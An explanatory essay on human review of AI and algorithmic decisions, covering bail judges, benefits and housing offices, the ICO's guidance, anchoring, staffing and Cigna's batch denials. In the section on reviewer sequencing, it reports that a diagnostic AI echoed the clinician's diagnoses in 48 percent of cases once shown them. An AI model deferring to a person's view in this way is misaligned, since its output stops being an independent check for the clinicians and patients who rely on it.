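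A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which is not an error. To separate that difference from skill, the researchers held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct expected if the city had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Some of those low scorers had been jailed, so the researchers couldn't observe how they would have behaved if released. They estimated the missing outcomes from the cases of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score, which they could do because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

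At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points (15 percent) more misconduct than the algorithm's ranking would have. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Of all the judges, nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. A single override policy would therefore suit some of these judges and not others.

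The two groups of judges had similar years of experience and used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used the rest of the file. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) also found that after a weaker judge dealt with a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, that judge's release rate in unrelated cases fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The stronger judges' rates did not fall in this way.

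Both the hotline workers and the judges had information the algorithm lacked, so access alone does not explain why the hotline workers did better. The hotline workers often had the correct version of a fact that the score had wrong, and the fact clearly mattered. The judges had extra facts of mixed value and had to decide which ones predicted anything. They also usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, at which they rarely asked the defendant a question. In the therapy example, the phone call about the partner moving out provides a useful fact, but a clinician's impression that the man's questionnaire sounds articulate may not be useful.

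### AI alone, people alone and both together

The hotline and bail studies concern simple scoring tools. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a language model on a task closer to checking a benefits claim. When a company that has bought old debts sues someone who does not respond, a court can rule for the company by default if its papers meet a list of legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model since overtaken by newer ones. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the passage in the file that it relied on.

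Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training session and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each requirement, including the score the assistant would have had without human review.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
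| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

The AI almost certainly helped the students in the study. With it, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took about a quarter less time. An office deciding whether to add a human to an existing system needs to compare the last two columns instead, which show what the students added to the AI. Students with the AI beat the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and the researchers could not rule out chance. The students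 caught most of the AI's mistakes but also accepted some that students working without it avoided.

In the last row, students with the assistant spotted 17 of the 18 requests that did not match the complaint, while unaided students spotted 11. The assisted students still scored two points below the AI alone, and nearly all their remaining errors were rejections of requests that were in order. A benefits reviewer with the same pattern of errors would catch almost every wrongly approved claim but reject a fair number of people who qualified.

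A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes on these files, so by the accuracy test, the students would have to override fewer correct answers to keep their small advantage.

### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

A system can be accurate on average and still treat one group unfairly, and lawmakers often rely on human oversight to prevent that. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's research centre tested this idea on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, while others had recommendations from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men.

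The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people adjusted its advice towards their own preferences. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

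Money may explain part of this result. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (about 91 percent versus about 85 percent). In interviews, participants also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer whose employer rewards accurate predictions has little reason to reject discriminatory predictions that are usually right.

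The pattern was starker in an American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people were given a total of 1,526 hiring tasks. In each task, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, and their names and student societies showed that two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured neither group, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people did too in up to 90 percent of cases, and it made little difference which group it was. Some participants were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes 13 percent more often.

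The study's design made the bias hard to resist case by case. The candidates were about equally good, so no choice looked like a mistake, and the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker. The discrimination was visible only across many choices, and each participant made four. A housing officer examining a single score of 48 is in the same position. She may find out that the mother is living in her sister's front room, but someone has to look at results across many files to tell whether the system gives low scores to single mothers in general.

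Recruiters in Denmark did better, narrowing the gender gap in an AI's suggestions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at the country's largest job portal, where an AI suggests candidates and recruiters may then search the database themselves. They divided the rate at which qualified women were listed by the rate for qualified men, so 1 means equal treatment. The ratio was about 0.70 for the AI's suggestions and 0.79 after recruiters had gone through them. The fairest lists came from recruiters who considered the suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

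Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the suggestions, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. The working conditions also made this sort of bias unusually easy to catch. The portal hid names, photographs, dates of birth and gender, which made it difficult for recruiters to act on any prejudice about women. Recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and had a search engine separate from the AI, whereas the American participants had five CVs, four minutes and nothing to compare the recommendation with.

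### Time and incentives

Reviewers need time to use whatever independent information they have. In the Los Angeles court whose cases the law students reviewed, attorneys have an average of four minutes to check a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment. The court had granted all 92, though six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The unaided students, who had ten minutes and an explicit checklist, rejected 73 percent of the requests with defects that serious. The students were new to the work, so expertise does not explain the difference. The study cannot separate the effect of the extra time from that of the checklist.

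Poland's job centres are an extreme case of reviewers changing almost nothing. From 2014, a computer used 24 items of data to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks made the final decision, but early statistics suggest that they overrode just under 1 in 100 results, as AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports. If the profile was wrong for 5 percent of people, for example, clerks corrected at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override was right.

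The low rate does not show that clerks agreed with the computer. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Most clerks lacked the time to consider results in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The procedure also discouraged overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system recorded every change of profile and required a typed justification, but did neither when clerks accepted the computer's result. Some clerks may also have influenced the result without overriding it, by choosing which of 22 set answers best matched what a person had said about their main obstacle to finding work. After a ruling by the Constitutional Court, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

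Recommendations can also shift blame away from the reviewer. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation are blamed less if the defendant then commits a crime. If that is right, reviewers sometimes accept an output without believing it is correct, and information about its accuracy would not change their behaviour much.

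Closer public scrutiny does not seem to make reviewers better at overriding algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. They had become more cautious about overriding, yet misconduct rates hardly changed.

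A clinician reviewing the case of the man with depression faces similar incentives. If she leaves him on the routine list and he comes to harm, she can point out that the system recommended that list. If she moves him up, she has to write down why and may have to explain to another patient's family why that patient waited longer.

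## Designing the review step

The clinician's incentives come partly from the way somebody designed her review. Offices can choose other designs, though any review that comes before the outcome takes effect goes through the same six steps:

1. The system's output arrives marked as a proposal.
2. The office assigns the case to a qualified reviewer.
3. The reviewer looks at the evidence.
4. The reviewer approves, changes or rejects the proposal.
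5. The reviewer records reasons.
6. The outcome takes effect.

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human review into five groups, according to whether they start in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, or outside pressures such as workplace demands. People tend to blame the person. The paper applies the scheme to the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel was looking down and bore the legal liability, but the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. A benefits reviewer has more time, but she can be just as badly placed to intervene if her screen hides the evidence or her account doesn't let her change the result.

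### The UK regulator's five criteria

The ICO explained what makes a person's involvement meaningful in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this has a real impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
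- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

A caseworker whose notes go to a manager has influence over the decision but no authority. The manager may have full authority but see only a one-line summary, which leaves out relevant data. If the office has already promised all nine flats when the housing officer opens the mother's file, the review comes too late to affect who gets one. The officer needs enough training to know that the model treats an address as stable even if it is someone else's living room, but she doesn't need to know how to build a model.

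The criteria apply to every decision about a person. The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks, because an office that reviews one case in ten leaves the other nine without any human involvement. The reviewer also has to step in before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Designing the system or typing in the applicant's details doesn't count as human involvement. Organisations should look critically at any profiling, which reviewers often find hard to explain or challenge, and keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

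The ICO's list omits some conditions that researchers consider necessary. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) starts from an account in which an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The ICO's criteria cover power and knowledge but don't mention tiredness, a manager's targets or the time available per file, so an exhausted officer could meet most of them on paper.

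The guidance is not yet final. According to the ICO (2026), the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and the final version is due in "Winter 2026". A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it would take into account when enforcing the law (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

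Offices have a motive to overstate their reviewers' role. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the UK's safeguards for automated decisions don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement. If an office wrongly claims such involvement, the applicant gets neither the safeguards nor a real review. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". It cites a government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67 percent reported significant checking.

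### What arrives, and who receives it

A proposal can be a verdict ("no offer"), a score, or just the relevant facts. Verdicts are quickest to act on, but they can sway reviewers more than the underlying score justifies. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and marked those at 60 percent or higher with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20 percent of the findings it rated 55 to 59 percent likely, but 48 percent of those it rated 60 to 65 percent likely. Such a small difference in likelihood can hardly explain that jump, so the triangle itself probably swayed them.

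A housing score of 59 is almost the same as 61, but the label "no offer" turns it into a refusal. The office could show the score and the facts behind it without the label, although officers who know the cut-off will still infer it. Whatever the format, nobody should act on a proposal before it has been reviewed. The review step has already failed if, before the reviewer decides, the system releases the appointment slot or a receptionist sees "refuse" on the screen and tells the caller she has been turned down.

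Giving each case to the next free reviewer keeps the queue short, but a file about a psychiatric disability may then reach someone who has only handled rent arrears. Sending it to a specialist avoids this, but the wait is longer and a few people end up deciding all cases of one kind according to their own habits. Reviewers should not pick their own files in either arrangement, because they will leave the hard ones at the bottom of the queue. Assignment is also working poorly if files pass from one person to another after being opened, or if reviewers have to ask a colleague to enter the decision they want.

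Faas and colleagues also identified a need for clear responsibilities when they asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that marked students' work. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses. Under a human override requirement, reviewers can't skip the rest, since each decision affects somebody, but they can spend five minutes on a plain case and thirty on a doubtful one.

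### Evidence first or recommendation first

The reviewer can read the whole file or a summary with links to its sources. Reading the whole file is safer but slower. For a long file, a sensible compromise is to require her to open the documents that a refusal would be based on, so that she isn't relying on the system's interpretation of them.

The reviewer may also need evidence about the system. Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability. He bases this on the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which an education secretary ordered a council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools. The secretary had not found out whether the council could select grammar school pupils without the teachers' help, and Lord Diplock considered that he had not informed himself adequately. A caseworker can't investigate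 the system for every file, so the office would have to test it and tell reviewers, for instance, that its scores are often too low for families living with relatives. English courts enforce the duty to inquire lightly, intervening only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

The office then has to decide when the reviewer sees the recommendation. If she sees it before forming a view, she may anchor on it, meaning she starts from it and usually adjusts too little. The office could instead have her record a provisional judgement first and revise it after seeing the recommendation. *Who Goes First?* compared the two arrangements, with 11 radiologists in one and 8 in the other.

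| | AI shown from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI over all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Findings just below the threshold that they reported | 20% | 25% |
| Findings just above the threshold that they reported | 48% | 40% |

Agreement over all findings was high in both groups mainly because most findings were plainly absent, so the flagged findings are more informative. The AI flagged 11 percent of all findings, but a majority of expert readers had judged only 7 percent to be present, so at least a third of the flags were wrong by that standard. Radiologists who judged first resisted the flags more and took no more time, but they were less likely to agree with the AI even when it was right. Judging first therefore seems to raise both the correction rate and the false override rate.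 These radiologists were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed to their own judgment.

Earlier experiments with lay participants had mixed results. *Who Goes First?* cites one that found marginal gains from judging first, one that found no difference, and one in which people relied less on wrong advice. Making people wait for the recommendation or ask for it improved their decisions but took more time. In a study of diabetes prediction described in *First Impressions* (2026), combining the AI's explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

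Making an estimate before seeing the AI's does not remove anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an estimate, saw the AI's, and on average moved about halfway towards it. An expert who first estimated 30 percent and then saw 50 would typically settle near 40. Anchoring was stronger under time pressure. People are less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching by 42 percent, after allowing for whether the AI was right. If half the people at one level of confidence would switch, about 37 percent would at the next level up. With only 27 participants the figure is rough, but it suggests that an office should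 not let reviewers' confidence decide which disagreements get a second look.

Moving towards the AI's opinion is good if the AI is usually right. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. According to a summary of the trial, accuracy was 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 percent when the clinician did, and 75 percent with conventional resources. The three-point gap between the AI going first and the clinician going first is small for a trial of this size, and it does not support the idea that the human must always go first.

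In the same trial, the AI was given the clinician's view when it answered second. It then repeated all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when it answered first, as The Brighter Side of News reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. An opinion shaped by the clinician's view is not an independent check on it. The office should therefore run the system before the reviewer starts, hide the result, and reveal it once she has saved her own view.

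On this evidence, having the reviewer judge the case before seeing the system's recommendation is a reasonable default for adverse decisions, though the expected gain in accuracy is small. It also lets the office see later what the reviewer thought before the system influenced her. Showing the recommendation first makes more sense when a decision is needed within minutes. For long files, a compromise is to start by showing the reviewer the passages the system flagged as relevant, without its conclusion, so that she still saves much of the time but has to form her own view.

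### One reviewer or two

A single reviewer has no backup if she misreads a file. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A benefits office can choose how many reviewers to use, and what it gains depends on both that number and the rule for combining their opinions.

The earlier example had 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, a correction rate of 60 percent and a false override rate of 2 percent. Suppose that every output is a recommended refusal, that two reviewers work without seeing each other's answers, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

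| Arrangement | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Errors left | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 19 | 39 | 1,000 |
| Two, and either can overturn | 42 | 38 | 46 | 2,000 |
| Two, and both must agree to overturn | 18 | 0 | 32 | 2,000 |
| Two, and a third settles disagreements | 32 | 1 | 19 | 2,061 |

Letting either reviewer overturn a refusal corrects the most wrongful refusals but leaves more errors in total than using a single reviewer. It is still slightly better than using a third reviewer if correcting a wrongful refusal matters five times as much as avoiding a false override. For the nine flats, where each mistake deprives a family of a home, the third reviewer is better.

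These gains shrink if reviewers make the same mistakes, and they often will. Two Michigan investigators applying the agency's wage averaging would both have confirmed the same false accusations. The second reviewer is more independent if she can't see her colleague's decision. Otherwise, disagreeing means contradicting both the recommendation and the colleague who signed off on it.

Requiring a second signature only for overrides would add just 49 reviews in the example, and the results would match the row in which both reviewers must agree. However, it would leave 12 people wrongly refused whom the first reviewer alone would have helped, and reviewers would learn that disagreeing with the system means involving a colleague. A second opinion on a random share of the refusals that reviewers uphold takes more reviews per correction, but it does not make overriding harder.

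### Reasons for overrides or for every decision

Requiring reasons only for overrides can encourage reviewers to approve recommendations they doubt. Suppose a reviewer handles twenty files a day, doubts the recommendation in five, and needs four minutes to write a reason. Approving all five saves her twenty minutes, which may decide whether she finishes on time. The rule still appeals to managers because overrides are rare and they want to know why staff are departing from a system the office paid for.

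The rule also makes overriding riskier for the reviewer than approving, because a supervisor can criticise the paragraph written to justify an override, while even a wrong approval leaves nothing to question. An unsure reviewer therefore has two reasons to agree that have nothing to do with the applicant. Poland's job centres had this rule and very few overrides, but the clerks were under other pressures to agree, so we can't tell from the Polish figures how much the rule contributed.

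Requiring reasons for every decision makes agreeing with the system as much work as overriding it. The reviewer with twenty files would spend 80 minutes a day writing, and if the office gives her no time for it, she will soon paste "I agree with the assessment" into every record. The form could instead ask which fact settled the case and what evidence pointed the other way, since specific questions are harder to answer with a stock phrase. Current models can draft convincing answers to both, so the reviewer should write hers before any draft appears, or she will again be able to agree with one click.

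Another option is to require reasons for every refusal, whether the system or the reviewer proposed it, and only a line for an approval. Applicants most need reasons when they are refused, and the office has to write to them anyway. This makes a tired reviewer more likely to approve, which may be acceptable for a payment with no fixed budget. In the housing office it would favour whichever family's file the reviewer opened first, so that office should require the same reasons for offers and refusals.

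### Blocking an outcome that nobody has decided

An office's policy may require human review, but its software can still send refusals that nobody has reviewed if it treats the AI system's proposals as decisions. Storing proposals and decisions separately guards against this. The AI system's account can create proposals, but only a reviewer's account can create decisions. The programs that send letters, stop payments, book appointments and allocate flats read only the decisions.

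Before any of those programs acts, the software checks that the case has a named reviewer with authority over that type of decision, a chosen outcome, a reason, and a decision time after the reviewer opened the file. It also checks that she saw the current version. If a new medical letter arrives or the system recalculates the score after she signs, the case goes back to her. If anything is missing, the outcome stays locked and the office gets an alert.

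Most ways around the lock look harmless. A button that approves fifty cases at once produces fifty valid records, so each case needs its own decision. If a timer closes a file after thirty days, the case is decided without a reviewer. Staff may also export a list of proposed refusals to a spreadsheet and post the letters from there. A manager may need an emergency route past the lock, but using it should record the manager's name and put the case at the top of the review queue. After every software update, somebody should try to release a test case that has no decision and confirm that the lock blocks it.

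The lock proves only that a person signed, so the office also has to save her provisional view and each later change separately to see what she contributed. Chiodo and colleagues argue that more frequent exchanges of information between human and machine during a decision make the intermediate steps clearer but make it harder to tell whose contribution led to a failure.

### While the case waits

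A locked outcome leaves the applicant waiting, and the interim rule determines what she has in the meantime.

| Interim rule | What happens before review | Safest when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing changes | Waiting does little harm, or a wrong outcome would be hard to undo |
| Grant provisionally | The person gets the help until a reviewer decides | Waiting does serious harm, and the office can end the help or bear its cost |
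| Act and review afterwards | The output takes effect at once | Even a short wait is dangerous, and a reviewer can soon undo most of a mistake |

While a decision is held for review, someone whose disability payment the system proposes to stop keeps getting the money, but someone whose new claim it proposes to refuse still gets nothing. An office should therefore hold a proposed cut in almost every case, but needs to consider more carefully whether to hold a proposed refusal.

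An office can work out roughly whether to hold a new claim or pay it provisionally. Let *q* be the share of waiting applicants who qualify, *G* the money the office would pay each person during the wait and could not recover, and *H* the harm, in money terms, that waiting does to someone who qualifies. Paying provisionally is better if *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *G*.

Suppose the payment is £110 a week and the queue lasts three weeks, so *G* is £330. If the system recommends refusal and is wrong in 10 percent of such cases, paying at once does less harm than a hold only if *H* exceeds £2,970, which might mean an eviction. If it recommends approval and is right in 90 percent of cases, *H* only has to exceed about £37, which a few late-payment charges would do. Where the law requires a person to check approvals too, it will usually be less harmful to pay at once and review later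 in the week. When the system recommends refusal, payment should normally wait for the review, unless the applicant could lose her home or go without food or medicine.

Provisional grants don't suit the nine flats, because the office would have to evict a family to correct a mistake. It should hold the flats until the review is done, even though they will stand empty for a few days. Acting before review is mainly for emergencies such as ambulance dispatch, where a person can check the case within minutes and send help if the system did not.

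In the UK, an interim step can itself be a significant decision, as in the ICO's example of automatically freezing a bank account because of suspected fraud. If a person reviews the decision only after it takes effect, the initial outcome is still solely automated, so the legal conditions for automated decisions apply to it. A general rule that people set in advance would probably avoid this problem. For example, if everyone with a disability payment under review keeps it until a reviewer decides, the system doesn't have to evaluate anyone to continue the payments.

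### Two records of the same refusal

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman with a broken hip asks her city for long-term help with washing and dressing. The city gives this help only for needs likely to last at least twelve months. The system recommends refusing her request because her surgeon expects the hip to heal within four months. Her file has 23 pages. The table shows two records that a reviewer might write.

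| | Token approval | Real review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Officer 114 | Officer 114, trained in disability assessment, with authority to grant or refuse |
| File opened | 14:02:11 | 10:05 |
| Documents read | None | Application, surgeon's letter, family doctor's notes |
| View before seeing the proposal | None | "Probably refuse. The hip should heal, but she mentions a tremor in her left hand that nobody has followed up." |
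| Proposal revealed | 14:02:11 | 10:17 |
| Further inquiry | None | Phoned the doctor's surgery at 10:22. A neurologist will see her on 14 January. No diagnosis yet. |
| Decision | Refuse, 14:02:29 | Refuse, 10:41 |
| Reasons | "Agree with assessment." | "The hip is likely to heal within four months. The tremor may last, but I have no evidence yet that it stops her washing or dressing. Such evidence would change my decision." |
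| Follow-up | None | Six weeks of short-term help. Reopen the file when the neurologist reports, without a new application. |
| Letter released | 14:02:30 | 10:42 |

Both records would pass a software lock that checks only for a name, an outcome and a reason, and both would count as agreement with the system. The token record took eighteen seconds and gives the woman nothing specific to challenge. After the real review, she still doesn't get long-term support, but she gets six weeks of help and knows what evidence could change the result.

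A language model could have written the longer reasons in seconds, so good prose is weak evidence of a real review. The phone call is better evidence because an inspector can ask the surgery whether anyone from the city called that morning.

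## Time, staffing and cost

The real review of the woman with the broken hip took 36 minutes, compared with 18 seconds for the token one. An office with thousands of cases a week would need a very large team to spend 36 minutes on each, so the length of a review depends largely on how many reviewers the office decides to employ.

### Forty reviewers or eight

Suppose a benefits office has an AI system that produces 4,000 high-stakes recommendations a week. If each review takes 15 minutes, the office needs 1,000 hours of review a week. A full-time reviewer has perhaps 30 productive hours a week after meetings, training and breaks. She also needs some slack, because files arrive unevenly and a few take an hour. If she spends 85 percent of her productive time on cases, she reviews for 25.5 hours a week. The office therefore needs about 40 reviewers, or about 8 if each review takes 3 minutes.

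The ICO values a manager's time at £35 an hour, including non-wage costs. At that rate, forty reviewers working 37 hours a week cost £51,800 a week, or about £13 per decision, and eight cost £10,360, or less than £3 per decision. Caseworkers probably earn less than managers, so the actual costs would be somewhat lower. The ICO's impact assessment for its draft guidance does not estimate the cost of reviewers. It estimates only the cost of reading the guidance, at £111 per organisation, which would pay for eight or nine of this office's reviews at £13 each. It attributes most other compliance costs to the legislation.

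The AI's share of the cost is shrinking. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. If the office's AI costs £1 per case now, the same performance would cost about 8p in a year, and the reviewers' share of the total would rise from 93 percent to more than 99 percent. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to market prices, and an office that always wants the strongest model may save much less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) mentions one breakthrough result that reportedly cost $3,000 to run. Still, a manager who has to reduce the cost of routine decisions will soon have to do it mostly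 by cutting staff.

If the office cuts its reviewers from 40 to 30 but keeps its weekly target of 4,000 cases, each case gets 11.5 minutes. With 20 reviewers, each gets less than 8. This lowers the standard of review even if nobody announces a change.

Something similar seems to have happened to doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, who decide whether the company will pay for treatment after a nurse has recommended refusal or been unsure. For *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) obtained monthly dashboards from early 2022 that listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. They multiplied each doctor's cases by the handle times and divided by the hours worked, and the result matched the dashboard's productivity score for 87 percent of the doctors. An office that uses 15 minutes per case to work out how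 many people to hire can use the same number to identify slow workers.

Debby Day, one of the slower doctors, checked the nurses' work closely. In one case, she found that a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the patient had injured a hip. Cigna put her on an improvement plan and warned that she could lose her job if her score did not rise. She says she asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions and nobody would tell her. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee. It says that handle times were averages, that the dashboard mainly helped it employ enough doctors, and that it does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. Whatever Cigna intended, a doctor scored on cases and minutes gets no credit for catching a mistake and a lower score for the extra time it takes.

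Managers may also promise time savings before anyone knows how long a proper check takes. Nevada's unemployment agency used to take three hours on average to decide an appeal, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Under its new process, a Google system reads the hearing transcript and drafts a decision in two minutes, and a referee checks it in another three to five, an official told Route Fifty (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). For 10,000 appeals, that would cut 30,000 hours of work to under 1,200.

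However, going from three hours to five minutes would be a 36-fold gain, and the state estimates that approvals have become only four times faster. Either five minutes is not typical or most of the delay comes from other steps. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* expected the savings only "if the review is very cursory". Five minutes might be enough for a referee who has just heard the case to check a draft properly, but not for one who has to read the transcript. According to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), the state's pandemic backlog had already fallen from 40,000 appeals to 10,000 by the summer of 2024, when Nevada was still planning to use the system, so the tool did not cause that drop.

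### 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna is better known for a different process, PxDx (procedure to diagnosis). Software checks the test or treatment on a doctor's bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the software proposes a denial, which a Cigna doctor signs. Internal records reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one described approving 50 at a time in ten seconds.

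300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each, or the work of about 340 reviewers for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors.

The savings also depended on review being nearly free. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. If so, reviewing these claims properly would have cost more than paying them, which Cigna had been doing without review. Requiring real validation would therefore push an insurer towards approving small claims automatically, whereas token validation lets it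 deny them at a profit, especially if few patients appeal, as Cigna expected (5 percent).

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays most of the claims it reviews, and leads to denials of less than 1 percent of the company's claims. It added that patients have already been treated by then and should not get a bill if they used a doctor in Cigna's network. The company also told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not explain further.

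In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a class action over the denials go ahead. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still taking evidence from witnesses in August 2026, as their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows. Even if Cigna's account of the software is correct, the 1.2 seconds is relevant to AI, because the time a doctor spends on a proposed denial does not depend on what kind of program proposed it.

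### Why busy reviewers have long queues

The 15 percent of time that the benefits office leaves free looks like an easy saving. For a single reviewer whose cases arrive at random, the average wait before she opens a file is

utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × average review time

If a reviewer averages 15 minutes per file and is busy 85 percent of the time, files wait an average of 85 minutes. If she is busy 95 percent of the time, they wait 285 minutes, which is most of a working day. She is doing only about a tenth more work, but she has a third as much free time to catch up after several files arrive together.

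The formula assumes that cases arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, that she takes them in order, and that many reviews are short and a few are very long. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the wait would be half as long. A rush every Monday morning would make the wait longer.

When reviewers share one queue, they wait for work less often and applicants wait less. If each reviewer has a separate queue, a file can wait behind a difficult case while another reviewer has nothing to do. With a shared queue, a file waits only when every reviewer is busy. The table gives the average wait in minutes under the same assumptions.

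| Utilisation | One reviewer | Four sharing a queue | Forty sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85 | 17 | less than 1 |
| 90% | 135 | 30 | less than 2 |
| 95% | 285 | 67 | about 5 |

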